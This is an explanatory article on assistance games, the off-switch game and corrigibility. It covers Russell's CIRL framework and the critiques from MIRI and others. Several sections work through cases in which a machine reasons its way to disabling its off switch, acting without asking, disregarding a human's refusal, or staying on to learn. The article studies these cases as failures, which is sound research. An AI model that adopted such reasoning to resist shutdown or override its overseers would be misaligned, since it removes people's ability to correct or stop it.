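# Should AI be built uncertain about human preferences? Assistance games and their critics

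## What is an assistance game, and what is wrong with fixed objectives?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. It has two players, a human and a machine. Both are scored on how well the outcome satisfies the human's preferences, but only the human knows them, so the machine has to learn them by watching, asking and listening. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, proposes the model as a new foundation for the field. He co-founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), whose work starts from the observation that no one knows how to turn "be good for humanity" into an optimisation problem.

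Much of the interest in the proposal concerns corrigibility, a machine's willingness to let the people responsible for it correct it, change it or switch it off. Russell and his colleagues argue that a machine unsure of human preferences has a reason not to disable its off switch. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, object that this reason weakens as the machine learns what people want.

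### The standard model

Most AI is built differently. People write down an objective, the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it, and people judge the machine's intelligence by how well it does so. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the standard model. A route planner might minimise travel time, while a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, maximises a reward. Economists call such an objective a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much someone wants it. A reward function is similar but scores each step instead of the final result. When outcomes are uncertain, the machine maximises expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

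All of this assumes that the objective is correct. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016), the paper that first formalised assistance games, begins with two cases where it is not. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. His wish was granted literally, which was a disaster because "everything" included his food and his family. In the other case, from Russell's textbook, designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy under that reward is to clean up some dirt, dump it back on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely.

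The designers wrote a bad reward function, and rewarding a clean floor instead of the act of cleaning would fix this robot's problem. But it would also give the robot a reason to keep people out of the kitchen. Russell claims that such patching never ends. As Quanta Magazine (2020) reported his argument, nobody can list every goal, subgoal, exception and caveat and weight them all correctly, or even know what the right ones are.

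A fixed objective works for a Go program because the rules define winning and the program can only place stones. A machine that acts in the wider world can bring about outcomes that nobody thought to assign a value, and a more capable machine can bring about more of them. It can also better protect the objective it was built with. Russell expects such machines to act pre-emptively to secure the stated goal, which turns a mistake in that goal into a loss of control. He points out that when a genie grants three wishes, the third is always to undo the first two, but a machine that is good enough at carrying out the first wish would have reason to prevent the third.

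Russell says that the standard model makes this future "almost inevitable", but the examples don't support such a strong claim. Midas is a myth, and the vacuum robot is a textbook exercise. They show that hard optimisation of a wrong objective can do harm, but not how wrong a carefully written objective would be or how much error people could live with. Russell still accepts the standard model as an extreme special case, which applies when people can specify everything relevant within the machine's reach.

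### Three principles

In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, Russell puts three principles in place of the standard model:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as it can.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes, ultimately, from human behaviour.

Both "preferences" and "behaviour" have very broad meanings here. Preferences are rankings of whole futures, including gambles between futures. Behaviour includes choices, commands, requests, permissions and inaction, as well as the things and institutions people have built.

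The second principle is about probabilities. Before seeing any evidence, the machine assigns a probability to each possible utility function. These probabilities are its prior. It revises them when it sees evidence, and the revised probabilities are its posterior. Russell adds that uncertainty changes nothing if the machine can never reduce it, a qualification that matters a good deal for later disputes. A machine that gives even odds to two utility functions and will never learn more acts exactly like a machine whose fixed objective is the average of the two. The new model is different because the machine keeps receiving information about preferences while it runs.

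Methods for extracting that information already existed. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell helped to start in the late 1990s, means inferring what someone wants from how they act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in the obvious plan of having a machine watch people, infer their reward function and then act on it. The first is that the machine would adopt the human's reward function as its own. After watching someone who wants coffee, it would end up trying to get coffee for itself, when it was meant to get coffee for the human. So the machine does need a fixed objective, which is to maximise reward *for the human*. The slogan that machines should have no fixed objective is loose in this respect, because the aim of serving the human never changes, even though the machine is unsure what that aim amounts to.

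Russell thinks that today's language models have a version of the flaw in the coffee example. In a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he argued that these models do not optimise a fixed objective in the old sense. Developers train them to imitate people, and because people act on goals, he thinks the models are likely to pick up human goals and pursue them as their own. His example was chatbots that try to persuade users to marry them. His evidence is one anecdote and an appeal to Occam's razor, so the claim is better read as a hypothesis than as a finding. Russell's objections to current AI therefore go beyond the case against fixed objectives.

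The second, less obvious flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person does the task efficiently, as though nobody were watching. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher explains the steps and shows where the spare coffee is, and a good pupil asks what the button with the steam symbol does. To allow for such teaching and questions, the model has to treat the human as a player too.

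### The game, part by part

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their version of the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Its parts are these:

- S, the set of states the world can be in.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the machine (R is for "robot").
- T, the transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state once both players have acted in the current one.
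- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, describes what this human actually wants.
- R, the reward function, which turns a state, a pair of actions and θ into a number. Both players receive that same number.
- P₀, the prior, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ.
- γ, the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones.

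The game begins with a starting state and θ drawn from the prior P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both the human and the machine know the prior. At each step, both observe the state, act, and see each other's action. The world then moves to its next state according to T. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

The machine's policy may depend only on past states and actions. The machine earns the reward but doesn't observe it, since it could often infer θ from the reward values. It therefore learns about θ from what the human does, whereas a system in ordinary reinforcement learning learns from the reward itself. Because both players want to maximize the same total reward, the human gains by teaching and the machine gains by learning, though their objectives don't explicitly reward either. An employer and an employee are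 in a similar position, except that the employee also has interests of their own. In the game, conflict arises only because the human knows θ and the machine doesn't.

The definition makes the strong assumptions that there is only one human, who knows θ perfectly, and that θ never changes. Russell notes that later versions relax some of this by allowing several humans, or humans who do not know their own preferences. The best pair of policies also requires the two players to agree on a strategy beforehand, as if someone could program both, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is "clearly infeasible in reality". They also prove that the players can reach the best possible result with policies that depend only on the current state and the machine's posterior, rather than the full history. This makes the game easier to handle, but large games still take a great deal of computation to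 solve.

### Paperclips and staples

In the paper's worked example, which can be solved by hand, a human and a machine make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and the prior treats every value as equally likely. The human moves first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The machine sees what the human makes, then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips, and the game ends.

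In the first case, the human ignores the machine and does what is best in her own turn, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an expert demonstration. She makes two staples if θ is below one half and two paperclips if it is above. One of each is her best choice only when θ is exactly one half. A machine that sees her make two staples can conclude only that θ is below one half. Its posterior is spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. The machine will get no further evidence, so it does best to act as if θ were that mean. At this point it is back in the standard model, with an average for its objective. Ninety staples have an expected value of 90 × 0.75 = 67.5, against 50 for the mixed batch, so it makes the staples.

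Now let θ be 0.49, so that the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she gives up 0.02 by making one of each. But if she makes two staples, the machine will make 90 more, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If she makes one of each, the machine infers that her preferences are nearly balanced and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

The same comparison works for any θ:

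| The human makes | The machine replies with | Total reward | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| one of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

Making one of each beats making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92 (about 0.446). It beats making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, or θ < 51/92 (about 0.554). Between those two values the human should make one of each, and at the end points she is indifferent. The machine has no reason to change its replies once she plays this way. When it sees one of each, its posterior for θ ranges from 41/92 to 51/92 with a mean of one half. At that mean, the mixed batch is worth 50, while a batch of only paperclips or only staples is worth 45.

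This proves that expert demonstrations are not always the best ones, even for a machine that expects an expert. But the gain from teaching is small in this game, and nearly all the benefit comes from watching the human at all. Averaged over the prior, the total is 51.5 if the machine ignores her, 69 if it learns from expert demonstrations and about 69.3 if she teaches.

### A simulated test of teaching

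Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried the idea on a larger problem, in which a robot had to find its way around a grid. Either 3 or 10 features determined the worth of each cell, and θ set how much each feature counted, positively or negatively. In the first half of a run, the human steered from the middle of the map while the robot observed. The robot then started from a random position and acted alone, using what it had inferred about θ. The researchers drew 500 values of θ at random and tested each with two kinds of demonstration. In the expert demonstration the human collected as much reward as possible, while in the teaching demonstration the human gave up some reward to take a path that would give the robot a better estimate of θ.

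In the illustrated example, the expert heads straight for the richest spot and stays there, while the teacher visits both rich areas. From the expert, the machine learns where the richest spot is and little else. Over the whole experiment, teaching did better on every measure. The main measure was regret, the reward the machine loses by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true θ. On the two secondary measures, which compare the inferred rewards and behaviour with the true ones, teaching's advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, presumably because there was less to teach.

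Both "humans" in the experiment were algorithms, and the one that taught had a correct model of how the machine learns. The experiment therefore supports the claim that teaching helps, but it provides little evidence about whether real users would teach this way. The researchers expect experienced users to do so.

A follow-up varied the human model, which is the machine's assumption about how a person's preferences produce their words and actions. When the model assumed random behaviour, the machine learned nothing from the demonstration. It also did badly when the model assumed near-perfect behaviour, because many values of θ lead to the same perfect path and the teacher could not show which one was correct. Regret was lowest when the model assumed a human who usually picks the better action.

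### Russell's position in 2026

The 2016 paper presented all this as a formal definition of "the value alignment problem". Russell now regrets the term "value alignment", according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of his October 2026 interview with The Information, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. He gave the interview after OpenAI had scrapped a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned, a decision he thought was "about time". According to the Ukrainian account, Russell said that he first used the term in 2014, and that people take it to mean building machines that match us perfectly and know exactly what we want, which he called unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

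This is mostly the old argument against the standard model, although the headline makes it sound like a retreat. If nobody can write the objective down completely, nobody can build a machine that has it exactly right from the start. The emphasis has changed somewhat, though. The 2016 paper ended with the hope of machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". If a machine can't know human preferences perfectly, it may get closer to that purpose without ever reaching it, and its safety then depends on how it behaves while it is still partly wrong.

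## Why would an uncertain machine let itself be switched off?

A machine with almost any fixed objective has a reason to avoid shutdown, even without a survival instinct, because being off lowers its chance of success. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the human's preferences changes this incentive.

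Their off-switch game is a one-round assistance game in which the machine is considering a single action. It has three options:

- It can act at once, leaving the human no chance to intervene. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
- It can switch itself off.

The action is worth some amount U to the human. She knows U, while the machine has only a probability distribution over it. Switching off is worth 0, whether the human or the machine does it. Acting at once includes both cutting the wire to the switch and going ahead without asking, so the game is as much about asking permission as about shutdown.

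### A hotel booking

Russell's example in *Human Compatible* is a machine assistant that could book the human an expensive hotel. It doesn't know how she feels about the price, so it considers every value of U, the booking's value to her, from −40 to +60 equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. Switching itself off is worth 0, so a machine that couldn't ask her would book.

Now suppose the machine asks first and the human never errs. There is a 60% chance that U is positive, in which case she approves and the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise U is negative, and she stops the machine, so the result is 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking. The gain comes entirely from the bad bookings she prevents, which have a 40% chance of arising and would be worth −20 on average.

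Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses what is best for her, waiting is never worse than the machine's other two options. If the machine also gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, waiting is strictly better than both. This holds even for a confident machine. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) changes the range to −10 to +90, so that the machine is 90% sure she wants the hotel. Booking is then worth 40 and waiting 40.5, so the machine still asks, but it gains only 0.5 by doing so.

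### The value of the answer

The proof closely resembles a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. The machine learns from the human's answer whether U is above or below zero, and it benefits because knowing this changes what it does.

Neth points out that this standard result requires the machine to maximise expected utility and to be certain that it will update its probabilities correctly when it learns something. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real machines would have to approximate it. A machine that gives any probability to updating incorrectly will do best to refuse free information in some situations. The same is true of some machines that give extra weight to the worst case, a kind of caution that designers might want. Deference is therefore not guaranteed, though Neth does not estimate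 how often it would fail.

The theorem also depends on a link between the human's decision and U. Suppose the machine treats her as part of the environment, like lightning, and expects her to allow any booking, good or bad, with a probability of 60%. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than booking at once. Whatever the probability, waiting is a mixture of booking and switching off, so it can't be worth more than the better of the two. Uncertainty about preferences therefore isn't enough to produce deference. The machine must already care about what is good for her, and it must believe that her decision carries information about it. As *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes, getting a machine to optimise a human's utility at all is a difficult open problem.

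### When the human makes mistakes

If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the booking is good or bad, she approves a good booking with probability 1 − e, which contributes 0.6 × 30 × (1 − e), and a bad one with probability e, which contributes 0.4 × (−20) × e. The total is 18 − 26e. Booking at once yields 10, so consulting her is better as long as e is below 8/26, or about 0.31. If she is wrong more often than that, the machine does better by booking without consulting her.

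The error can also occur in communication. Neth gives the case of a noisy channel on which the machine sometimes hears "no" when she said "yes", and the arithmetic is the same. A more confident machine tolerates far fewer such errors. With the range from −10 to +90, waiting is worth 40.5 − 41e, so an error rate e of just over 1% is enough to make the machine book without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is optimal for a completely certain machine only if the human never errs, and even then it only ties with the best alternative.

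People don't make mistakes at a constant rate, however. They are more likely to get a decision wrong when little depends on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with an S-shaped curve: the human almost always approves a very good action, almost always stops a very bad one, and is close to a coin flip when U is near zero. If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

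Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

The terms are as follows:

- Δ is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative, so the machine waits when Δ is positive.
- σ² measures how uncertain the machine is about U.
- π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, which depends on U, and π′ is its slope. E[π′] is the average slope over the values of U that the machine considers possible. It is large when small improvements in the action make her noticeably more likely to approve.
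- |μ| is the size of the expected gain or loss from acting, and so the amount at stake if someone overrules the machine's best guess.
- C is a correction, meaning that the human does overrule that guess, and Pr(C) is its probability.

The first term is what the machine gains because corrections don't come at random, and the second is what it would lose by waiting if they did. For a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the hotel example, and a human who never errs, the result is 10.8 − 3.6 = 7.2, close to the 8 found above.

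A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool is the opposite case. The car is nearly certain that it should keep driving, so σ² is small. Whether the toddler presses the button has almost nothing to do with how well the car is driving, so the slope is close to zero. The first term is then close to zero too, and Δ is roughly equal to the second. If the toddler is as likely to press the button as not, Δ is about −μ/2, and the car should not offer the button.

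Few people would object to that conclusion about a toddler, but the machine estimates σ² and π itself. If it overrates its own knowledge or underrates an adult's judgement, it will reach the same conclusion about the adult.

The formula requires a normal distribution. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop that requirement and allow any belief and any pattern of human error. They show that the machine's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each of those two cases. The last two separate the kinds of mistake that e combined. In the hotel example, if a is the chance that she stops a good booking and b the chance that she allows a bad one, waiting is worth 18(1 − a) − 8b. It beats booking at once when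 18a + 8b is less than 8. If she approves everything (a = 0, b = 1), waiting and booking at once are worth the same. Waiting can be worse only if she stops good bookings, and it is always worse if she stops more than 44% of them, even if she catches every bad one.

In the one-machine game, a machine defers more to a more reliable human. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) adds a second machine. Each machine can take one of two actions or ask the human, who decides correctly with a fixed probability. Neither machine is sure whether its best action depends on what the other does. But for some combinations of beliefs, a machine becomes more inclined to ask as the human becomes less reliable. The paper's definition of corrigibility requires both machines to ask, and a designer would have to check that the machines' beliefs lead them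 to do so.

### Should a machine always obey?

If people err, a machine that obeys every order can do no better than the people giving the orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a longer interaction in which a human gives an order at each step and the machine uses all her orders so far to decide whether to follow it. They prove that the best machine obeys every order if and only if the human always gives the best one. Otherwise the machine does better by sometimes disobeying, because many slightly unreliable orders together reveal her preferences better than the latest one alone.

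In simulations, the machine became less obedient as it learned the human's preferences, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. People who made more mistakes eventually gained more from the machine's independence, but the gain came more slowly because their orders were less reliable evidence of what they wanted.

All of this assumes the machine correctly models what the human might care about. When Milli and colleagues left relevant features out of the model, the machine disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes the human would have been better off with a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features made the machine more obedient. They therefore want machines to err on the side of obedience while their models are poor, and in the long run to decide for themselves when to obey. They also found that a simple way of estimating preferences, picking those that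 best explain the human's orders, has this bias early on. A machine that uses it will follow the first order whenever any preference-estimating machine would.

### Why not make the machine very uncertain?

Uncertainty makes the machine wait, so a designer might try to add more of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who builds a machine for an unknown customer. The designer knows from market research how preferences vary among customers, and the machine will get a noisy reading of this customer's preferences. To make the machine more deferential, the designer can program it to treat the reading as noisier than it is.

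More uncertainty strengthens the machine's incentive to wait, but beyond a certain point it makes the machine less useful. The machine is most valuable when its uncertainty is exactly what the evidence justifies. A machine with too little uncertainty is hard to correct, while one with too much is ineffective, because the human can only approve or reject what it proposes, and a machine that has learned almost nothing about her can't pick a good proposal. This loss is steeper when there are more actions to choose from. An assistant considering a single hotel can leave the decision to the human and lose little, but an assistant choosing among ten thousand has to know something about her before it can make a useful suggestion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that incentives for oversight will probably be harder to create as the machine's decisions become more complex, which is when oversight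 matters most.

### Learning first, then deciding whether to ask

In the original game, the machine's belief about U is given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which the machine learns about U from the human. She first sends the machine a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The machine uses them to estimate her utility function, and then acts, does nothing or defers to her. She is boundedly rational, so she may choose wrongly between options that are close in value, both in her comparisons and in her final decision. Both players know the prior and how noisy her choices are.

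The main results of 2016 still hold. An uncertain machine always does best to defer to a human who never errs. If the human sometimes errs, a machine with no uncertainty never defers, while an uncertain one defers when the gain from her knowledge outweighs the loss from her mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues then add a cost for communication. A machine without uncertainty then no longer defers even to a human who never errs, because asking has a cost and the machine would learn nothing from the answer. In the hotel example, even an uncertain machine would stop asking if each question cost more than 8.

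They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine received 30 noisy comparisons. One version kept only its best estimate of the utility function, much as an ordinary neural network would, and it never deferred. Three versions that tracked their uncertainty, with varying precision, all deferred in some cases and made similar decisions. Since the first result follows directly from the proof, the more informative finding is that a rough measure of uncertainty does nearly as well as an accurate one. The researchers warn that models without such a measure "risk disabling their own off-switch", but in the simulations the version without one went ahead or did nothing without asking.

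A sequel, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), examines people who have no preference between two options because they can't compare them. If forced to choose, they may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. To the machine, this inconsistency looks like error, which weakens its reason to defer. The standard way of collecting human feedback on language models forces people to make such choices.

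### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

In every version so far, the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, removes this assumption but keeps the other conditions favourable to deference. The two players share one payoff, the human is perfectly rational, asking carries no penalty and the game lasts one round.

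In their example, the human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The machine has a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the machine knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
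|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks before running the code, the human has to decide without knowing the code type. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she lets it run. The expected payoff is 1. The two do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking, which gains 3 or loses 1 depending on the version, and asks only about modern code, which the human stops on version 1.0 and allows on 2.0. The expected payoff is then 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does better. So a machine should sometimes act without asking the human, even when it fully shares her goal and she is perfectly rational.

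Garber and colleagues also prove that always deferring is optimal if the human knows everything the machine knows, and that the machine never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can, counterintuitively, make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the human at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and the machine always waits. Once she sees the full number, the best payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but to reach it the machine has to run one type of code without asking.

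Communication solves the problem in the original example. If the machine can tell the human which type of code it has, she can make every decision correctly, so the payoff rises to 2 and the machine always defers. This works because one short message conveys all of the machine's information. When the channel is too narrow for that, widening it slightly can make the machine defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which a single additional possible message turns a machine that always defers into one that almost never does. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

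The machine in this model bypasses the human only when that raises their shared payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff may not capture everything she cares about. If it leaves something out, a machine that avoids her veto to maximise the payoff may be acting against her, and she has lost the chance to stop it. Instead of relying on a single shared payoff, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the machine a small set of separate utility functions and proves that they make it corrigible in an adapted version of Garber's game.

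## Does deference disappear once the machine has learned enough?

In the off-switch game, the machine can find out what the human wants only by proposing an action and accepting her answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this an important limitation of their model. If the machine had another source of information, they wrote, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

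MIRI turns that possibility into a general argument against assistance games. It argues that a machine that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to defer to them, a problem it calls fully updated deference. Scott Alexander explained the argument on his blog Astral Codex Ten in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which also included replies from Russell and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder.

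### The missing option

Suppose a powerful machine believes that a human values only one of three products, blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, and considers each equally likely. It starts making blue paperclips and she reaches for the off switch, so it infers that blue was wrong. In Alexander's version, it can then carry on with blue, switch to red paperclips, switch to yellow staples, make half red paperclips and half yellow staples, or let her switch it off.

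If the machine picks either red paperclips or staples, it has a 50% chance of being exactly right. If it makes half of each, it is certain to achieve half the possible value. All three options therefore have an expected value of half the maximum. If the machine lets the human switch it off, she will pursue what she wants herself. She may be far less capable than the machine, but she knows the goal, so shutdown is the best choice if she can achieve more than half of what the machine could achieve by pursuing the right goal. With a thousand equally likely and incompatible goals, she would need to achieve only more than a thousandth. She could also repair the machine and restart it, so she wouldn't have to work without its help.

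So far this supports Russell. But MIRI adds a sixth option, in which the machine avoids shutdown, studies people until it knows which product they want, and then makes it. This achieves nearly the full value, which a less capable human can't match, so deference came out best only because the original list left this option out.

The argument applies even before the machine has learned anything. A machine that expects to learn later already has a reason to resist being switched off, because shutdown now would prevent the eventual result. MIRI also appeals to the rule that rational agents can't expect their beliefs to shift in a predictable direction, because they would already have made the shift. If people can foresee that a machine will end up wanting to run things without them, a sufficiently capable machine can foresee it too and will act on it from the start. Designers therefore can't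 count on a safe period while the machine is still ignorant.

Designers might try to make the uncertainty permanent, so that the machine never expects to resolve it. But the machine has a reason to defer only if the human's behaviour carries information about her preferences, and in that case it can learn from watching her. If her behaviour carries no such information, the machine has no reason to obey when she reaches for the switch. A machine that can never reduce its uncertainty is therefore back to pursuing a fixed objective.

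Alexander distinguishes two ways for AI alignment to succeed. One is to build a sovereign, a machine that acts on its own judgment of what is good for people and need not accept correction, so its judgment has to be right. The other is to build a corrigible machine, whose mistakes are tolerable because people can stop it and try again. On MIRI's account, an assistance game played to the end produces a sovereign, and Alexander writes that nobody realistically expects to get a good one on the first try or even the thousandth.

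MIRI's argument is about knowledge of preferences, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that even a machine that knew the human's utility function perfectly could need an off switch, because she might know some other fact, which the machine doesn't, that makes its plan disastrous. This reason to defer remains even after the machine has learned all it can about her preferences, but it too will probably weaken as machines learn more of what people know.

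### The hotel booking again

In the hotel example, where the booking's value U lies between −40 and +60, waiting for the human's answer is worth 18 − 26e if she errs with probability e. Now suppose the machine can discover U without her, perhaps by going through her past bookings and bank statements, at a cost c. It would then book if U is positive and not otherwise, which is worth 18 − c. Learning beats waiting whenever c is below 26e. (It also has to cost less than 8, or booking at once would be better still.)

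If the human never errs, learning is never better for the machine than waiting, however little effort learning takes. If she is wrong 10% of the time, waiting is worth 15.4, and learning is better whenever the effort subtracts less than 2.6 from the payoff. Once the machine knows U, it has nothing to gain from asking.

The machine still has an incentive to find out the truth after she has said no. At the same error rate, she rejects 42% of proposals, and one in seven of those is a good booking, worth 30 on average. Obeying her is worth 0. Staying on to find out the truth is worth 30/7 − c, or about 4.3 − c, where c is the loss from checking. If c is less than about 4.3, the machine does better by checking than by obeying, even though she is probably right.

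Neth traces this to a difference between learning and deferring. A machine that defers gives up the option of booking the hotel after she has refused. In his version of the example, where U ranges from −10 to +90, a machine that expects a 2% error rate would book the hotel whatever she said. The machine can hear her answer without harm, but is worse off if it has to obey it. Such a machine has an incentive to listen to people but may then ignore them, which Neth calls "cold comfort".

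Repeated decisions create a similar problem without any outside source of information. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a machine with 100 rounds and two possible actions. The machine proposes the first action, and the human orders it to switch off. In a one-round game it would obey, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on and propose the second action. The post's remedy is to give the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the action without shutting down the machine. An order to switch off then means that none of the machine's proposals is worthwhile, so it has no reason to stay on.

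The remedy assumes she doesn't make mistakes, and people make more of them when judging long plans. The machine could ask about one small step at a time, but the questions would take up so much of her time that the machine would do best to skip some. Encouragingly, the post finds that machines that disobey in these examples typically pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan she rejected. This behavior depends on the machine treating her refusal as evidence against the plan.

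### When the prior is wrong

When the machine in the examples above ignores the human, it does so because it has correctly calculated that this is better for her on average. If the machine's prior or human model is misspecified, meaning it contains an error that further evidence does not correct, then ignoring her may no longer be better for her.

Suppose the designers assume that everyone likes a good hotel and give the machine a prior spread evenly from 0 to 60, but this human can't afford the hotel and U is −20. The machine expects 30 from booking at once and 30(1 − e) from waiting, so if there is any chance of human error it books without asking. If she tries to shut it down, it concludes that she has made a mistake, because its prior contains no value of U at which stopping the booking would be right. Its estimate stays at 30 however many times she refuses. With the original prior and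 a 10% error rate, a single "no" would have lowered its estimate from 10 to about −13.

Carey's MIRI-supported paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows the same failure resulting from a programming error. The human's preferences depend on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to her, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases the programmers have made a sign error, and the machine calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, so either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the machine takes the risky action whatever it learns about θ and whatever she tells it, even if she orders it to shut down. In the 5% of cases where the sign error coincides with θ = 1, she loses 50, which lowers her average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, her average result is negative.

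Carey explains that the earlier theorems don't apply here because they assume that the machine has the correct posterior. He then tries to repair the game by hard-coding the machine to shut down when told to. The human can now order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which gives an average result of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can find a way around the point where the button works, it takes it. A large reward for shutting down makes even a properly working machine seek shutdown. Compensating the machine for exactly what it would lose by shutting down makes it indifferent to shutdown, so it will avoid the button for even the smallest benefit.

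Carey also shows how a safeguard that Milli and colleagues had proposed can fail. Under their proposal, the machine obeys for a trial period and acts independently afterwards only if its model has predicted the human's orders well. In Carey's counterexample, the machine can't tell a good action from a bad one and treats them as the same. It predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the trial and then performs the bad action every time. Carey instead wants a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors. The machine would also need some incentive to keep the module. He thinks designers could fit this into the CIRL framework.

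Carey chose his numbers to make the loss large, and we can't infer from them how common such errors would be. But the faulty machine starts out just as uncertain about θ as the sound one, and this doesn't protect anyone because its uncertainty is about the wrong thing.

### Russell and Yudkowsky's exchange

Alexander's post describes a machine that has absorbed one human preference and missed the rest. It plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. People try to shut it down, arguing that if it lets them build the world they want, that world will at least contain plenty of the right colour. The machine asks what their favourite colour is, and they say red. It kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The machine was uncertain about human preferences and consulted people, but nothing they could tell it would have made it doubt that it should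 make paperclips.

Russell replied that this machine is certain of a very bad utility function. That could happen, he argued, only if its designers had given zero probability to everything except paperclips in one of three colours. A sound prior always gives the true utility function some probability, so evidence can still correct the machine.

A broad prior lets human feedback correct the machine's error, but it doesn't give the machine a reason to wait for that feedback. In the hotel example, suppose the designers put 1% of the prior on values from −40 to 0 and the other 99% on values from 0 to 60. If the human errs 10% of the time and her mistakes are independent, three refusals are enough to make the machine decide against booking. But at the outset, the expected value is 29.5 for booking at once and 26.7 for waiting for her answer, so the machine books without asking her.

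Yudkowsky answered that a machine can stop deferring without being certain of anything. It stops exploring once it expects to lose more by gathering further evidence than it would gain, and then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. For any rule that people now know how to state, he expects this average to be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. This claim is much stronger than the claim that the machine would stop deferring, and he asserts it in the exchange without deriving it.

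Russell also applied the off-switch game to MIRI's sixth option. He argued that continuing to observe is an action, so the machine should put it to the human like any other, unless it is already certain what she will decide. He also saw no problem with observing if it is guaranteed to be harmless. The first argument requires a human who rarely errs. If she errs 10% of the time and the machine loses little by learning, the hotel example gives the opposite result. The second argument addresses only the observing, while MIRI worries more about what the machine does afterwards.

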